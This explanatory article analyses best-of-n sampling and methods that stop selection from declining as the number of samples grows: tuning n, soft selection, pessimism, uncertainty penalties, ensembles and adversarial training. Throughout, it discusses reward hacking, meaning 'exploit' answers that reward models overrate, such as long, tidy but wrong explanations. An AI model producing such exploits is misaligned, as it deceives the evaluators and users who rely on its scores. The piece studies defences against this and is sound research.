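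Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy only on questions that majority voting got wrong and for which at least one solution in the pool was correct. Accuracy rose with the size of the pool, even though a larger pool should make the verifier's task harder by adding wrong solutions that it might accept. The rise is more impressive because requiring a correct solution favors small pools. In a pool of two with at least one correct solution, even a random choice is right at least half the time.

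Their explanation is that correct solutions vary in quality. Some reach the right answer but skip a step or make a harmless mistake, and the model may mark these as wrong. A larger pool is more likely to include a carefully written correct solution, which is easier to recognize. They call this effect implicit scaling.

On one AIME question, for example, the verifier gave its highest score to the only correct solution among 200. That solution's answer was 601, while 124 others gave 1, so majority voting returned 1. The verifier scored the correct solution at 98 percent and the highest-scoring wrong one at 76 percent.

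This is consistent with the ceiling formula, which applies to a fixed pass mark, because choosing the highest score in a larger pool works like raising the pass mark. Implicit scaling means that the ROC curve is steep near the origin, because the highest scores go mostly to correct solutions.

The same verifier would do poorly with a fixed pass mark. On difficult MATH questions, with the pass mark set to balance the two kinds of error, it rejected 14 percent of correct solutions and accepted 17 percent of wrong ones. At these error rates, by the formula, retrying until a solution passed would give a correct solution 56 percent of the time on a problem with p = 0.2, and 5 percent of the time with p = 0.01.

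Self-verification still fell well short of perfect selection. It chose a correct solution for 46.7 percent of LiveBench's spatial reasoning puzzles, although the pool contained at least one correct solution for 95.6 percent. On LiveBench's olympiad questions, it did slightly worse than majority voting, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the questions' unusual format.

The full procedure was also expensive and would have cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time. Discarding weak solutions early lowered this to about $200, and using a cheaper model as the verifier lowered it to $12. Accuracy with the cheaper verifier was lower on all four tests, and on LiveBench Math it was about the same as with majority voting by the larger model.

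Language models in early 2025 were often poor verifiers without such careful prompting. Zhao and colleagues collected wrong solutions that had caused trouble in their experiments and had other models judge them. GPT-4o identified 31 percent as wrong, and o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, identified 69 percent. These models are now outdated and the examples were unusually hard, so the figures don't describe current systems or ordinary mistakes.

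The evidence for implicit scaling comes from one model family and pools of at most 200 solutions, so rare wrong solutions with very high scores could still reverse the trend in much larger pools.

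## Can tuning the sample count or softening the choice avoid the decline?

Both methods can avoid the decline if true reward can be measured on a sample of similar prompts. Those measurements show how many answers to draw before true reward peaks, or how much to loosen the preference for the top-scoring answer so that extra draws do little harm. Neither method makes the reward model better at recognizing good answers, so most of the potential gain from a larger budget is still lost. Some stopping rules that use only the reward model's scores save computation, but most of them can't detect a decline.

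### Finding the peak with labeled answers

HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best n from a calibration set, which is a collection of answers with both a proxy reward and a true reward. The true rewards might come from a language model acting as a judge, or from a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. The method has three steps:

1. Replace each proxy reward with u, the share of the reference model's answers that score lower.
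2. Estimate r(u), the average true reward of answers at each u.
3. Find the n that solves ∫ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1, and round it to a whole number.

The left side of the equation is the slope of average true reward as n grows. A slightly larger n makes answers above u = e^(−1/n) more likely to win and answers below it less likely. At n = 4, this threshold is the 78th percentile. At the peak, the effects of these two changes on average true reward cancel.

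Suppose true reward equals u up to the 95th percentile of scores and is zero above it. The average true reward of best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) · 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

| n | Best-of-n | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The equation gives n = 3.94, which rounds to 4. From n = 14 onward, best-of-n does worse than a single draw, so the choice of n matters a lot here. But as the last column shows, a batch of 30 almost always contains an excellent answer, and stopping at 4 misses most of those answers.

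HedgeTune assumes that the curve has at most one turning point, which isn't always true. If the curve has two, the equation has two solutions, one of which is the low point between two rises. A safer approach is to compute the whole curve from the same labeled answers, using the subset-counting method from *WebGPT*, and find its highest point.

The number of labels needed depends on n. The winner of best-of-100 comes from the top 1 percent of scores 63 percent of the time, but 1,000 labeled answers chosen at random include only about ten from that top 1 percent. It is more efficient to label a larger share of the high-scoring answers and correct for the oversampling when averaging. Precision matters less if the peak is broad, as it is on the curve Gao and colleagues fitted.

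### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-n draws n answers as usual, then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the answer's proxy reward. At λ = 0, every answer in the batch is equally likely, which is equivalent to drawing only one answer. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n, which always returns the highest-scoring answer.

With the six ticket-price answers from the start, best-of-6 always returns the wrong answer of 40 dollars. Soft best-of-6 with λ = 1 returns that answer 44 percent of the time and a correct one 37 percent of the time. The best λ raises the share of correct answers only to 38 percent, while ordinary best-of-2 is correct 47 percent of the time. Drawing fewer samples can therefore work better than softening the choice among many.

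Softening's main advantage is that true reward doesn't collapse as n grows. If λ stays fixed, the distribution of chosen answers approaches a limit. When the scores are percentiles between 0 and 1, no answer in that limit is more than λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) times as likely as in a single draw. Ordinary best-of-n can make the highest-scoring answers almost n times as likely.

In the example with the worthless top 5 percent, the best λ for a very large batch is about 4.6. With that λ, the average true reward is 0.59 and stays there however many answers the program draws. That is much better than best-of-30 but slightly worse than best-of-4.

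Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with a random n. It sets n to 1 plus a number drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, so it always generates at least one answer and generates μ + 1 on average. It then returns the highest-scoring answer.

Best-of-Poisson randomizes the batch size to approximate the policy with the highest average proxy reward for a given KL divergence from the reference model. That optimal policy weights every possible answer by e^(λr). Sampling from it directly is impractical because it requires adding up the weights of all possible answers. Best-of-Poisson comes very close to it with a single parameter. When scores are uniform and the two policies have the same average proxy reward, their KL divergences from the reference model differ by at most 0.007 nats.

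This closeness applies to proxy reward, not true reward. Best-of-Poisson averages best-of-n over different values of n, so its average true reward cannot exceed that of best-of-n at the best n. In the example, its average true reward peaks at 0.60, with an average of about 4.5 draws.

The calibration set can also support stricter rules than any of these methods. If it shows that answers with the top 5 percent of scores are worthless, a program could draw 100 answers and return the one with the tenth-highest score, for an average true reward of about 0.87. Soft best-of-n can't do this, because it always gives the highest-scoring answer the largest probability. But skipping the top answers is risky if the drop in true reward comes at a different percentile on each prompt, because it discards the best answers on prompts where the reward model is accurate.

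### What the regret bounds prove

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyze when softening should help. They put both rewards on a percentile scale, so that an answer's reward is its chance of beating a fresh draw from the reference model. They first prove that, with scores between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most

log(n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−λ))).

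As n grows, this limit approaches λ instead of growing forever.

They also bound the regret, which here is the gap between the best possible true reward and the average true reward of the chosen answer. For soft best-of-n, the bound has three parts:

- The error of the reward model contributes √E · (√A + √B). Here A is 1 divided by the probability that the reference model writes an answer with the highest proxy reward, and B is the same for the highest true reward.
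- The limited number of draws contributes √(2 log(1 + (A − 1)/n)), which shrinks to zero as n grows.
- The softness of the choice contributes (log B)/λ, because a soft rule sometimes passes over the best answer.

The error E is (1/λ) · log of the average of e^(λd²), where d is the difference between proxy and true reward. E is close to the average squared error when λ is small and approaches the largest squared error on any answer as λ grows. The bound for ordinary best-of-n has no softness term but uses that largest squared error. A softer choice therefore has the smaller bound when the reward model is usually accurate but badly wrong on a few answers, and ordinary best-of-n has the smaller bound when the reward model makes no errors.

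These bounds are far too loose to use for setting λ. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the reference model writes a best answer 5 percent of the time, n is 256, and the reward model mislabels 5 percent of answers. The bound for soft best-of-n is smallest at λ = 1.9, where it is about 5.2, while the bound for ordinary best-of-n is about 9.3. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 1, so neither bound guarantees anything. Comparing the bounds also doesn't show which method has lower regret. In their experiments, Aminian and colleagues chose λ by trying a range of values.

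### Tests on language models

In the one-prompt experiment described earlier, where Khalaf and colleagues controlled the reward model's errors, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ was the gentler rule that beat best-of-n. They varied the region of misleading scores from the top 5 to the top 20 percent. They measured success by the chance that the chosen response's true reward was at least 10 percent higher than a random response's. The experiment confirms that the methods work when the errors have the expected shape, but it can't show how often real errors have that shape.

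Their second experiment used trained reward models. The reference model was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, provided the true reward. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by AlpacaRM. Half the proxies were trained on clean labels, and the other half on data with 25 percent of the labels flipped. They used four random seeds for each combination of dataset size and label noise, for a total of 32 proxies, which scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

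The results varied between proxies:

- With some proxies, true reward rose and then fell. This sometimes happened with clean labels, but the fall was clearer with noisy labels and with less training data. Tuning n or μ found the peak. Soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached about the same height and then stayed nearly flat as n grew.
- With others, selection lowered true reward from the start. The best setting was then n = 1 or λ = 0, which means ignoring the reward model.
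- A few showed reward grokking, with true reward falling or staying flat at small and medium n, then rising at large n. Khalaf and colleagues leave the explanation for future work.

Because of the third pattern, tuning n over a small range may miss the best value. The paper also doesn't mention a separate set of prompts for testing the chosen settings. The results therefore show that good settings exist for these proxies, but not how well settings chosen on one set of prompts work on another.

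Aminian and colleagues ran a similar test with prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model wrote up to 256 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o judged how harmless the chosen ones were. With Beaver, a weak reward model for this task, best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening the choice reduced the decline. With the stronger ArmoRM, heavy selection was much less of a problem.

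The choice of reward model mattered far more than the softening. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmlessness stayed within a few hundredths of 0.5 with Beaver at every setting, but reached about 0.8 with ArmoRM. The judge's scores may also be less precise than they appear, because its instructions define scores of 0, 1 and 2 but then list the options as "1, 2, or 3".

### Adjusting the choice to each prompt

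Best-of-Tails, the method from Hsu and colleagues, sets the strictness separately for each prompt and needs no true-reward labels to do so. It is more cautious when many answers score close to the maximum, the situation that Hsu and colleagues consider risky. It works as follows:

1. Put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and sort them from highest to lowest.
2. Take the top K scores, where K is about √n. For each, divide the distance from 1 to the next score down the list after these K by the distance from 1 to the score itself, and take the logarithm. The average of these logarithms is κ.
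3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts.
4. Pick an answer at random, with probability proportional to (1 + (α − 1)λr)^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential in the score, as in soft best-of-n. At α = 2, they grow only linearly with the score. The method moves between these two extremes.

Suppose a batch has 16 answers, so K = 4, and let κ₀ = 0.1. If the five highest scores are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, then κ is 1.11 and α is 1.92. If the five highest scores in a second batch of 16 are 0.60, 0.58, 0.57, 0.56 and 0.55, then κ is 0.06 and α is 1.39. With λ = 100, the top answer in the first batch is only 1.11 times as likely to be chosen as the fifth, compared with 8,100 times in soft best-of-n. In the second batch, it is 1.24 times as likely, compared with 148 times.

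The rule is therefore gentle even on prompts where it is supposed to be bold. When λ is very large, the weight is nearly proportional to r^(1/(α − 1)). On a prompt with the median κ, α is 1.5 and the weight is r². If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, choosing from a very large batch with these weights gives the same distribution as best-of-3. This goes a long way toward explaining why true reward wouldn't collapse at large n. (The proof behind the formula includes a shift of the scores that the published algorithm leaves out. With the shift, the choice would be stricter.)

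Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MATH and the mathematics and chemistry sections of MMLU. They used three reference models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and the same four reward models as Huang and colleagues, with n up to 1,024. They report that ordinary and soft best-of-n often declined at large n, while the linear rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails did better than all three with Mistral and Gemma-RM on MATH. It only matched best-of-n with Llama-3-3B and Llama-RM on MMLU, and it behaved like the linear rule with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and Gemma-RM on GSM8K. So adapting to the prompt sometimes helps, but not consistently.

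The estimate of κ is also imprecise, with a standard error of about κ/√K, or half its value when n = 16. Hsu and colleagues warn that it can be noisy below n = 50 and misleading when the scores form several clusters. The estimate also depends on which score counts as the maximum. If the maximum in the example were twice as high, all the scores would be half as large, and κ for the first batch would fall from 1.11 to 0.05. Using the median as κ₀ partly corrects for this, because κ falls on other prompts too. A larger problem is that we can't tell from the shape of the score distribution whether the top answers are good.

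### Deciding when to stop while sampling

Another approach is to use the scores so far to decide when to stop drawing answers. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats this as a "Pandora's box" problem, in which opening each box costs money and only the best prize counts. Its algorithm draws a minimum number of answers, estimates how the high scores are distributed, and stops when another draw no longer seems worth the compute. *BEACON* (2025) uses a Bayesian version that updates its estimates of the average score and the spread after each draw. It stops sooner if the best score so far is far above average, and continues longer if the estimated spread is large.

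These rules maximize proxy reward minus a penalty for each draw, so they don't protect against errors in the proxy. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a known average and a standard deviation of 1. If the penalty is 0.1 points per draw, the best rule is to stop at the first answer that scores more than 0.90 standard deviations above average, which takes 5.4 draws on average. If the penalty is 0.01, the threshold rises to 1.94 and the average number of draws to 38.

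In the example where the top 5 percent of scores belong to worthless answers, the rule with the higher cost gives an average true reward of 0.64, slightly better than best-of-4. The rule with the lower cost gives zero, because every answer above its threshold is worthless. Any protection in this example comes from the cost of computing, and it disappears when that cost falls.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a rule that tries to detect a decline. The rule splits each problem's scores into a higher and a lower group and assumes that the answers in the higher group are correct. If the lower group has the wider spread, which is the condition for a decline, sampling stops early.

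The rule makes the wrong decision when the lower-scoring group with the wider spread contains the correct answers. This is the reward-grokking case, where stopping early gives up the later recovery. The program can make this rarer by stopping early only when the groups' average scores differ by at least 1 point. With that condition, it could still stop early in 57 percent of the cases at risk of a decline, and stopping early could do harm on only 0.4 percent of problems. These percentages come from particular reward models, so anyone using a different one would need labeled answers to check them.

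A rising average can also hide a growing number of bad answers. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) tested best-of-n on 1,000 prompts from a movie review dataset. Average true reward improved as n rose from 1 to 32, but the number of unacceptable answers that the reward model rated as good rose from 104 to 210. The paper recommends drawing small batches in a loop instead of one large batch. But if the loop continues until an answer passes, accuracy is still limited by the verifier's errors, even with smaller batches.

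### One setting for prompts with different peaks

A single n can be a poor compromise when prompts differ. Suppose, as in the earlier example with two turning points, that correct answers score between the 50th and 90th percentiles on half the prompts and in the top 0.1 percent on the other half. Best-of-3 works best on the first kind and is correct 60 percent of the time. The second kind needs thousands of draws, and best-of-10,000 is correct almost every time. Using the right n for each kind gives an overall accuracy of 80 percent, while no single n does better than about 50 percent.

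*Whether or Where?* recommends separate calibration curves for individual prompts or groups of prompts when the combined curve has more than one peak. Its rule is to stop at the first n on each curve where one more draw no longer raises average true reward. Separate curves require more labels, and it must be possible to tell which group a prompt belongs to without knowing which answers are correct. In the example, separating the two kinds of prompts by subject would help only if subject were related to where the correct answers rank.

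Calibration also goes out of date. The percentiles describe one reference model's answers, so a new model can move the peak even if the reward model and the prompts stay the same. A developer who updates the model every few months would have to repeat the labeling each time.

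## Can penalizing uncertain scores or improving the evaluator avoid the decline?

Penalizing uncertain scores and improving the evaluator can both reduce the decline, and some penalties remove most of it. But in the broadest test, a penalty did only about as well as best-of-n with a well-chosen n. A better evaluator can also raise the peak because it changes which answers score highest. However, much of the evidence for the newest training methods comes from reinforcement learning rather than best-of-n.

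### A score threshold with linear weights

InferenceTimePessimism, an algorithm from Huang and colleagues, limits how strongly selection can favor any answer. It has two settings, the number of draws n and a positive number β that sets how cautious the choice is. Scores must lie between 0 and a known maximum R. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold T at which max(score − T, 0), averaged over the batch, equals β.
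3. Go through n answers one at a time. Accept each with probability max(score − T, 0)/(R − T), and return the first one accepted.

The published algorithm draws a new batch for the third step, while the experiments reused the first batch. If no answer passes, the published version returns one more randomly drawn answer, but the experiments used best-of-n instead.

Suppose a model writes each of the six ticket answers equally often, the maximum score is 3, and β is 0.5. The threshold is then 1.3. Three scores exceed it, by 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6. These amounts add up to 3, which is an average of 0.5 over the six answers.

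| Answer | Proxy reward | Chance of acceptance | Share of returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three lowest-scoring answers | 1.3 or less | 0% | 0% |
| 39.60, with no working | 1.8 | 29% | 17% |
| 39.60, with two lines of working | 2.2 | 53% | 30% |
| 40, with a long, tidy explanation | 2.9 | 94% | 53% |

The algorithm returns a correct answer 47 percent of the time and uses 3.4 draws on average. A larger budget doesn't change that percentage. With best-of-n on the same model, accuracy peaks at 45 percent at n = 3 and falls to 3 percent at n = 20.

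### Why more draws can't break through the floor

In best-of-n, increasing n adds candidates but also makes selection stricter. InferenceTimePessimism separates these two effects. With β fixed, extra draws improve the estimate of T and make it more likely that some answer passes. The distribution of returned answers approaches a limit in which no answer is more than (R − T)/β times as likely as in a single draw. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, this bound is at most 11. Weighting answers by e^(score/β) instead could make a rare answer about 22,000 times as likely if nearly all the others scored zero.

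The limiting distribution maximizes the average proxy reward minus β(C − 1)/2. C is the coverage coefficient, which is the ratio of an answer's probability of being returned to its probability in a single draw, averaged over the returned answers. (C − 1)/2 is a version of the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large values of this ratio more heavily than KL divergence does.

This penalty is closely related to the reward model's error. Let ε² again be the average squared error over the reference model's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy overestimates the returned answers by at most ε√C on average. For any β,

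ε√C ≤ βC/2 + ε²/(2β),

because the right side minus the left side is half of a square. Subtracting the right side from the average proxy reward therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for the true reward. Apart from a constant, that minimum is what the algorithm maximizes, which is why Huang and colleagues call it pessimism.

The inequality also limits how much worse selection can be than returning a single random draw. A single draw has no penalty, so the distribution the algorithm chooses must have a penalized proxy reward at least as high as the draw's. Its average true reward is therefore at most ε + β/2 + ε²/(2β) below that of a single draw. With β = ε, the loss is at most 2ε. If the typical error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, selection can lower the average true reward by at most 0.02, however large n becomes. If the typical error is 0.4, the limit is 0.8, which offers little protection.

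Compared with a better policy whose coverage coefficient is C, the regret is at most a constant times

√(C·ε²) + βC + ε²/β,

once n is larger than about R/β, up to a logarithm. A large β makes the algorithm pass over too many good answers, and a small β makes it trust the scores too much. The best choice is β = ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal to ε√C. No selection method can guarantee much less than that. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, β would be about 0.003, and ε√C is about 0.03. The corresponding figure for best-of-n is 0.1, again leaving out constants and logarithms. The better guarantee takes about 300 draws instead of 100.

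True reward can still fall as n grows if it starts above the floor. The theorem only limits how far it can fall.

### Results against tuned and untuned best-of-n

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on the same pools of answers they had used for best-of-8,192. The table shows each method's percentage change from single-draw accuracy with the weakest reward model, OASST, and with ArmoRM, one of the two strongest.

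| Reference model and task | OASST, best-of-8,192 | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-8,192 | ArmoRM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −6 | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | −4 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12 | 4 | 64 | 53 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20 | 10 | 102 | 91 |

With OASST, pessimism turned these losses into small gains, but with ArmoRM it reduced best-of-n's gain for Mistral. In the full results, pessimism had the higher average in 20 of 22 comparisons with OASST and Gemma-RM, but in only eight of 22 with Llama-RM and ArmoRM. Many of the differences are within the margin of error.

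The comparison favors pessimism because the researchers reported the best β for each combination but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. When they also tuned n, the two methods performed similarly, as their theory predicts for tasks with right and wrong answers. On these tasks, the algorithm mostly prevents performance from declining as n grows and does little to improve on the best performance that best-of-n reaches.

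A very small β should reproduce best-of-n, so the losses with ArmoRM may mean the researchers did not try small enough values. In tests with Mistral, many values of β reduced the decline, but avoiding it completely usually took tuning. Tuning β requires answers with known true reward, just as tuning n does, but a developer who has found a good β can raise n without worrying about passing the peak.

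The algorithm needs about as much computation as best-of-n if it reuses the first batch, and up to twice as much if it draws a second. A larger β makes it stop sooner.

### A random choice from the top scores

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule that draws n answers, keeps the n/M with the highest scores (rounding up), and returns one of these at random. For n up to M, this is ordinary best-of-n. For larger n, more draws don't make selection stricter, and no answer is ever more than M times as likely to be returned as in a single draw.

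Among all rules with that limit, this one gives the highest average rank by proxy reward. For large n and M = 10, its answer outscores a fresh draw 95 percent of the time, the same as in best-of-19. But best-of-19 can make the very highest-scoring answers almost 19 times as likely, compared with 10 times for the random choice. The random choice therefore achieves the same average rank with less exposure to errors among those answers.

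The earlier example with ordinary answers, good answers and rare exploits shows the benefit. The exploits have the highest scores but a true reward of zero.

| n | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, random choice from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

Best-of-n peaks at 0.85 in this example, at n = 23, so the rule raises the peak as well as preventing the fall. It works well here because the good answers fill most of the top tenth. If only one answer in 1,000 were correct, a random choice from the top tenth would be correct at most 1 percent of the time. A single value of M, like a single n, can therefore be a poor compromise between easy and hard prompts.

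The guarantee for this rule is about win rate, the chance of beating a fresh draw from the reference model. If p is the reward model's pairwise error, then up to a constant, the regret is at most M·p + 1/n plus the part of the comparison policy that the rule can't reach with cap M. Only the 1/n term depends on n, and it shrinks as n grows.

Sriraman and Block also prove that, for any factor c, there is a problem on which InferenceTimePessimism's win-rate regret is at least c times that of the new rule, even when each method uses its best setting. The problem they construct has the same three kinds of answer as the example above. InferenceTimePessimism weights answers by how far their scores exceed the threshold, so an exploit with a much higher score than the good answers gets much more weight.

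Suppose ordinary answers score 0, good ones 0.1 and exploits 1. The best threshold for InferenceTimePessimism is then 0. Good answers are 20 times as common as exploits, but each exploit gets ten times the weight of a good answer, so a third of the returned answers are exploits and the win rate is 63 percent. Choosing at random from the top-scoring tenth of answers wins 90 percent of the time, and always returning a good answer would win 95 percent. If good answers scored 0.8 instead, the random choice would still win 90 percent of the time because it uses only the ranking, and InferenceTimePessimism would almost match it.

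This result doesn't contradict the guarantee Huang and colleagues proved, which depends on squared error. In the example where good answers score 0.1, the typical error is 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, so their result guarantees almost nothing. When the sizes of the scores are accurate, a rule that uses only ranks discards useful information.

The new rule takes no more compute than best-of-n, but choosing M still requires labeled answers. The argument for it is theoretical and includes no tests on language models. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the main method when a decline at large n isn't a concern.

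### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Both rules limit selection without estimating which particular scores are unreliable. A method called caution, from Yu and colleagues, makes a separate estimate for each answer. It reverses an idea from reinforcement learning called curiosity, in which a program gets a bonus for reaching situations that a trained network predicts poorly. Caution subtracts a penalty for the same kind of error:

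1. Take the internal features that the reward model computes for an answer, here the output of its tenth layer.
2. Train a second, simpler network to predict these features on typical answers from the reference model.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. A large error suggests that the answer is unlike the typical ones.
4. Put the errors and the proxy rewards on a common scale, subtract the weighted error from the reward, and return the answer with the highest result.

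Training the second network requires prompts and sampled answers, but no labels. Yu and colleagues used at most 5,000 examples from the GSM8K training set and a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory. At inference time, computing the penalty takes about as much work as computing the reward.

The tests of caution used the OpenAssistant reward model and the three tasks described earlier, with n up to 512. The second network was trained only on GSM8K answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

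| Task | Reward alone, n = 512 | Combined, peak | Combined, n = 512 | Penalty alone, peak | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The combined score did much better at n = 512 than the reward alone, but accuracy still fell from its peak by 1.5 points on GSM8K and by 7.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard. The peak on GSM8K was 3.3 points higher than with the reward alone. On the other two tasks, the peak rose by about one point, which is within the margin of error.

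The paper also reports a 15.5 percent relative gain on GSM8K, which compares caution's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at n = 512, after the decline. At n = 512, the two methods differ by 9.6 percentage points, or 13 percent in relative terms.

Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's weight from 0 (reward only) to 1 (penalty only). GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2 percent at weight 0 to 76.0 at 0.4 and 81.0 at 0.8, then fell to 79.8 at 1. The penalty also needs features that are relevant to the task. When the second network learned to predict a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent.

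When the second network copied the design of the reward model's layers, its prediction error was about half that of a simpler version, but best-of-n accuracy at n = 512 was lower, at 80.2 percent compared with 82.2 percent. The researchers think the more accurate network also predicted well on unusual answers, so its errors were less useful as a warning.

They also prove that caution helps in a simplified model where the true reward depends on a few features of an answer and the reward model also responds to irrelevant ones. Typical answers vary only in the relevant features, so the second network's error measures the irrelevant part, and the penalty can suppress it. As n grows, caution comes arbitrarily close to a perfect chooser in relative terms. But the irrelevant part is the same kind of noise as in the winner's curse, which reduces the gain from best-of-n without causing a decline.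 The theorem therefore explains how a penalty can increase the gain but doesn't explain how it prevents a decline.

### Why the penalty did better without the reward

On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty alone did better than the penalty and reward combined. On BIG-Bench Hard at n = 512, adding the reward cut accuracy from 22.1 to 11.0 percent. When answers were chosen by reward alone, accuracy collapsed as n grew. Purely random rewards would have left accuracy about the same at every n, so the highest rewards must have gone disproportionately to answers that the grader marked wrong. Yu and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar, harder problems, the reward model relies mainly on surface features that happened to accompany good answers in its training data.

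The penalty may simply favor answers that look familiar, including ones that give the final result in the expected format, rather than recognize good reasoning. A network trained only on GSM8K answers has no obvious way to judge a logic puzzle. In one GSM8K problem, the task is to find the average number of birds someone sees per day over a week: 50 in total on the first two days, none on the third, 120 in total on the next two, then 20 and 90. An answer with a high reward counted the two-day totals twice and got 64.29. The answer the penalty favored had the correct average, 40, but it also put the result after four hash marks, as the prompt asked, and the wrong answer didn't. The example therefore can't show whether the penalty responded to the reasoning or the format. A simple format check might provide some of the same gain with almost no computation.

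The penalty can also reject correct answers for being unusual. On the competition problem that Zhao and colleagues describe, only one of 200 solutions was correct, and a rule that favors typical answers could easily discard it.

### Several evaluators instead of one

An older way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste and colleagues tested two cautious ways to combine the models' scores. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score any model gives the answer, and uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average score minus a multiple of the variance.

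Suppose three reward models score two of the ticket answers.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.60, with working (correct) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.03 | 1.9 | 0.02 |
| 40, with a long explanation (wrong) | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 2.07 | 0.6 | 1.08 |

The plain average still selects the wrong answer, but both cautious rules select the correct one. Selecting by the lowest score is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer, but a single model that underrates a good answer can keep it from being selected.

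None of these rules helps when all the models overrate the same answer. Suppose nine in ten exploits in the earlier example fooled only some of the models and no longer received high scores. Exploits would in effect be ten times rarer, but best-of-n would still select the remaining ones at very large n. An ensemble can therefore raise the peak and delay the decline, but it doesn't remove the cause.

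Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes early research on ensembles similarly. Reward models trained on similar data tend to learn the same biases, such as a preference for long answers. When they do, their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

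Five reward models cost about five times as much to train and run as one. A good reward model can be nearly as expensive to train as the underlying language model, and Yu and colleagues note that organizations usually train only one reward model per domain.

Combining different kinds of existing evaluators avoids the need to train a new one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) presents Weaver, which combines several imperfect evaluators and gives more weight to those with higher estimated accuracy. The gain can be large if their errors are independent. On the earlier problem that a model solves 1 percent of the time, an answer that passes the verifier is right 17 percent of the time. If a second, equally good verifier makes independent mistakes, an answer that passes both is right 80 percent of the time, but the figure stays at 17 percent if the second verifier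 makes exactly the same mistakes as the first.

Weaver's fitted accuracy curves suggest that combining evaluators can raise the accuracy that repeated sampling reaches. When an 8-billion-parameter model answers college-level MMLU questions, Weaver's curve levels off at about 84 percent, compared with 72 percent for majority voting. The curve for pass@k approaches 99 percent, so even the combined evaluator misses many correct answers. Weighting the evaluators makes little difference on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, where the fitted curves at 100 samples give about 69 percent for Weaver and 68 percent for a naive ensemble.

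Weaver's main drawback is the compute needed to run several evaluators on every candidate. The fitted curves are not evidence against a decline at larger budgets, because they come from a formula in which accuracy can never fall.

### Staying close to the rest of the batch

The other answers in a batch can also help identify which high scores to distrust. Jinnai and colleagues' regularized best-of-n (2024) increases each answer's reward by a bonus based on its average similarity to the rest of the batch. Choosing by similarity alone is called minimum-Bayes-risk selection, because it picks the answer with the lowest expected mismatch, treating each of the others as possibly correct.

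In the batch of six ticket answers, suppose two answers count as similar only if they give the same final figure. Each answer of 39.60 matches one of the other five, for an average similarity of 0.2, and the rest match none. The wrong answer of 40 scores 0.7 points more than the higher-scoring correct answer, so the correct one wins if the weight on similarity is greater than 3.5. Like majority voting, the rule favors a wrong answer if most of the batch shares it.

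The method needs no labels except to choose the weight, and no extra training if a suitable measure of similarity already exists. Yu and colleagues report that it improved on best-of-n but consider it impractical at larger budgets, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of n. Comparing every pair among 128 answers takes 8,128 comparisons, and among 8,192 answers about 34 million. The program can avoid this if it represents each answer as a list of numbers and measures similarity by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Comparing each answer with the batch's average then gives the same ranking, and the computation grows only in proportion to n.

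Like caution, this method can raise the peak when wrong answers with inflated scores are unusual. It can lower the peak if the best answers are unusual too.

### Training on answers that fool the evaluator

Adversarial training is meant to correct the reward model itself. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* uses reinforcement learning to generate answers that exploit strong reward models, then adds these answers to the reward models' training data. The retrained reward models were harder to exploit, and language models trained against them performed better.

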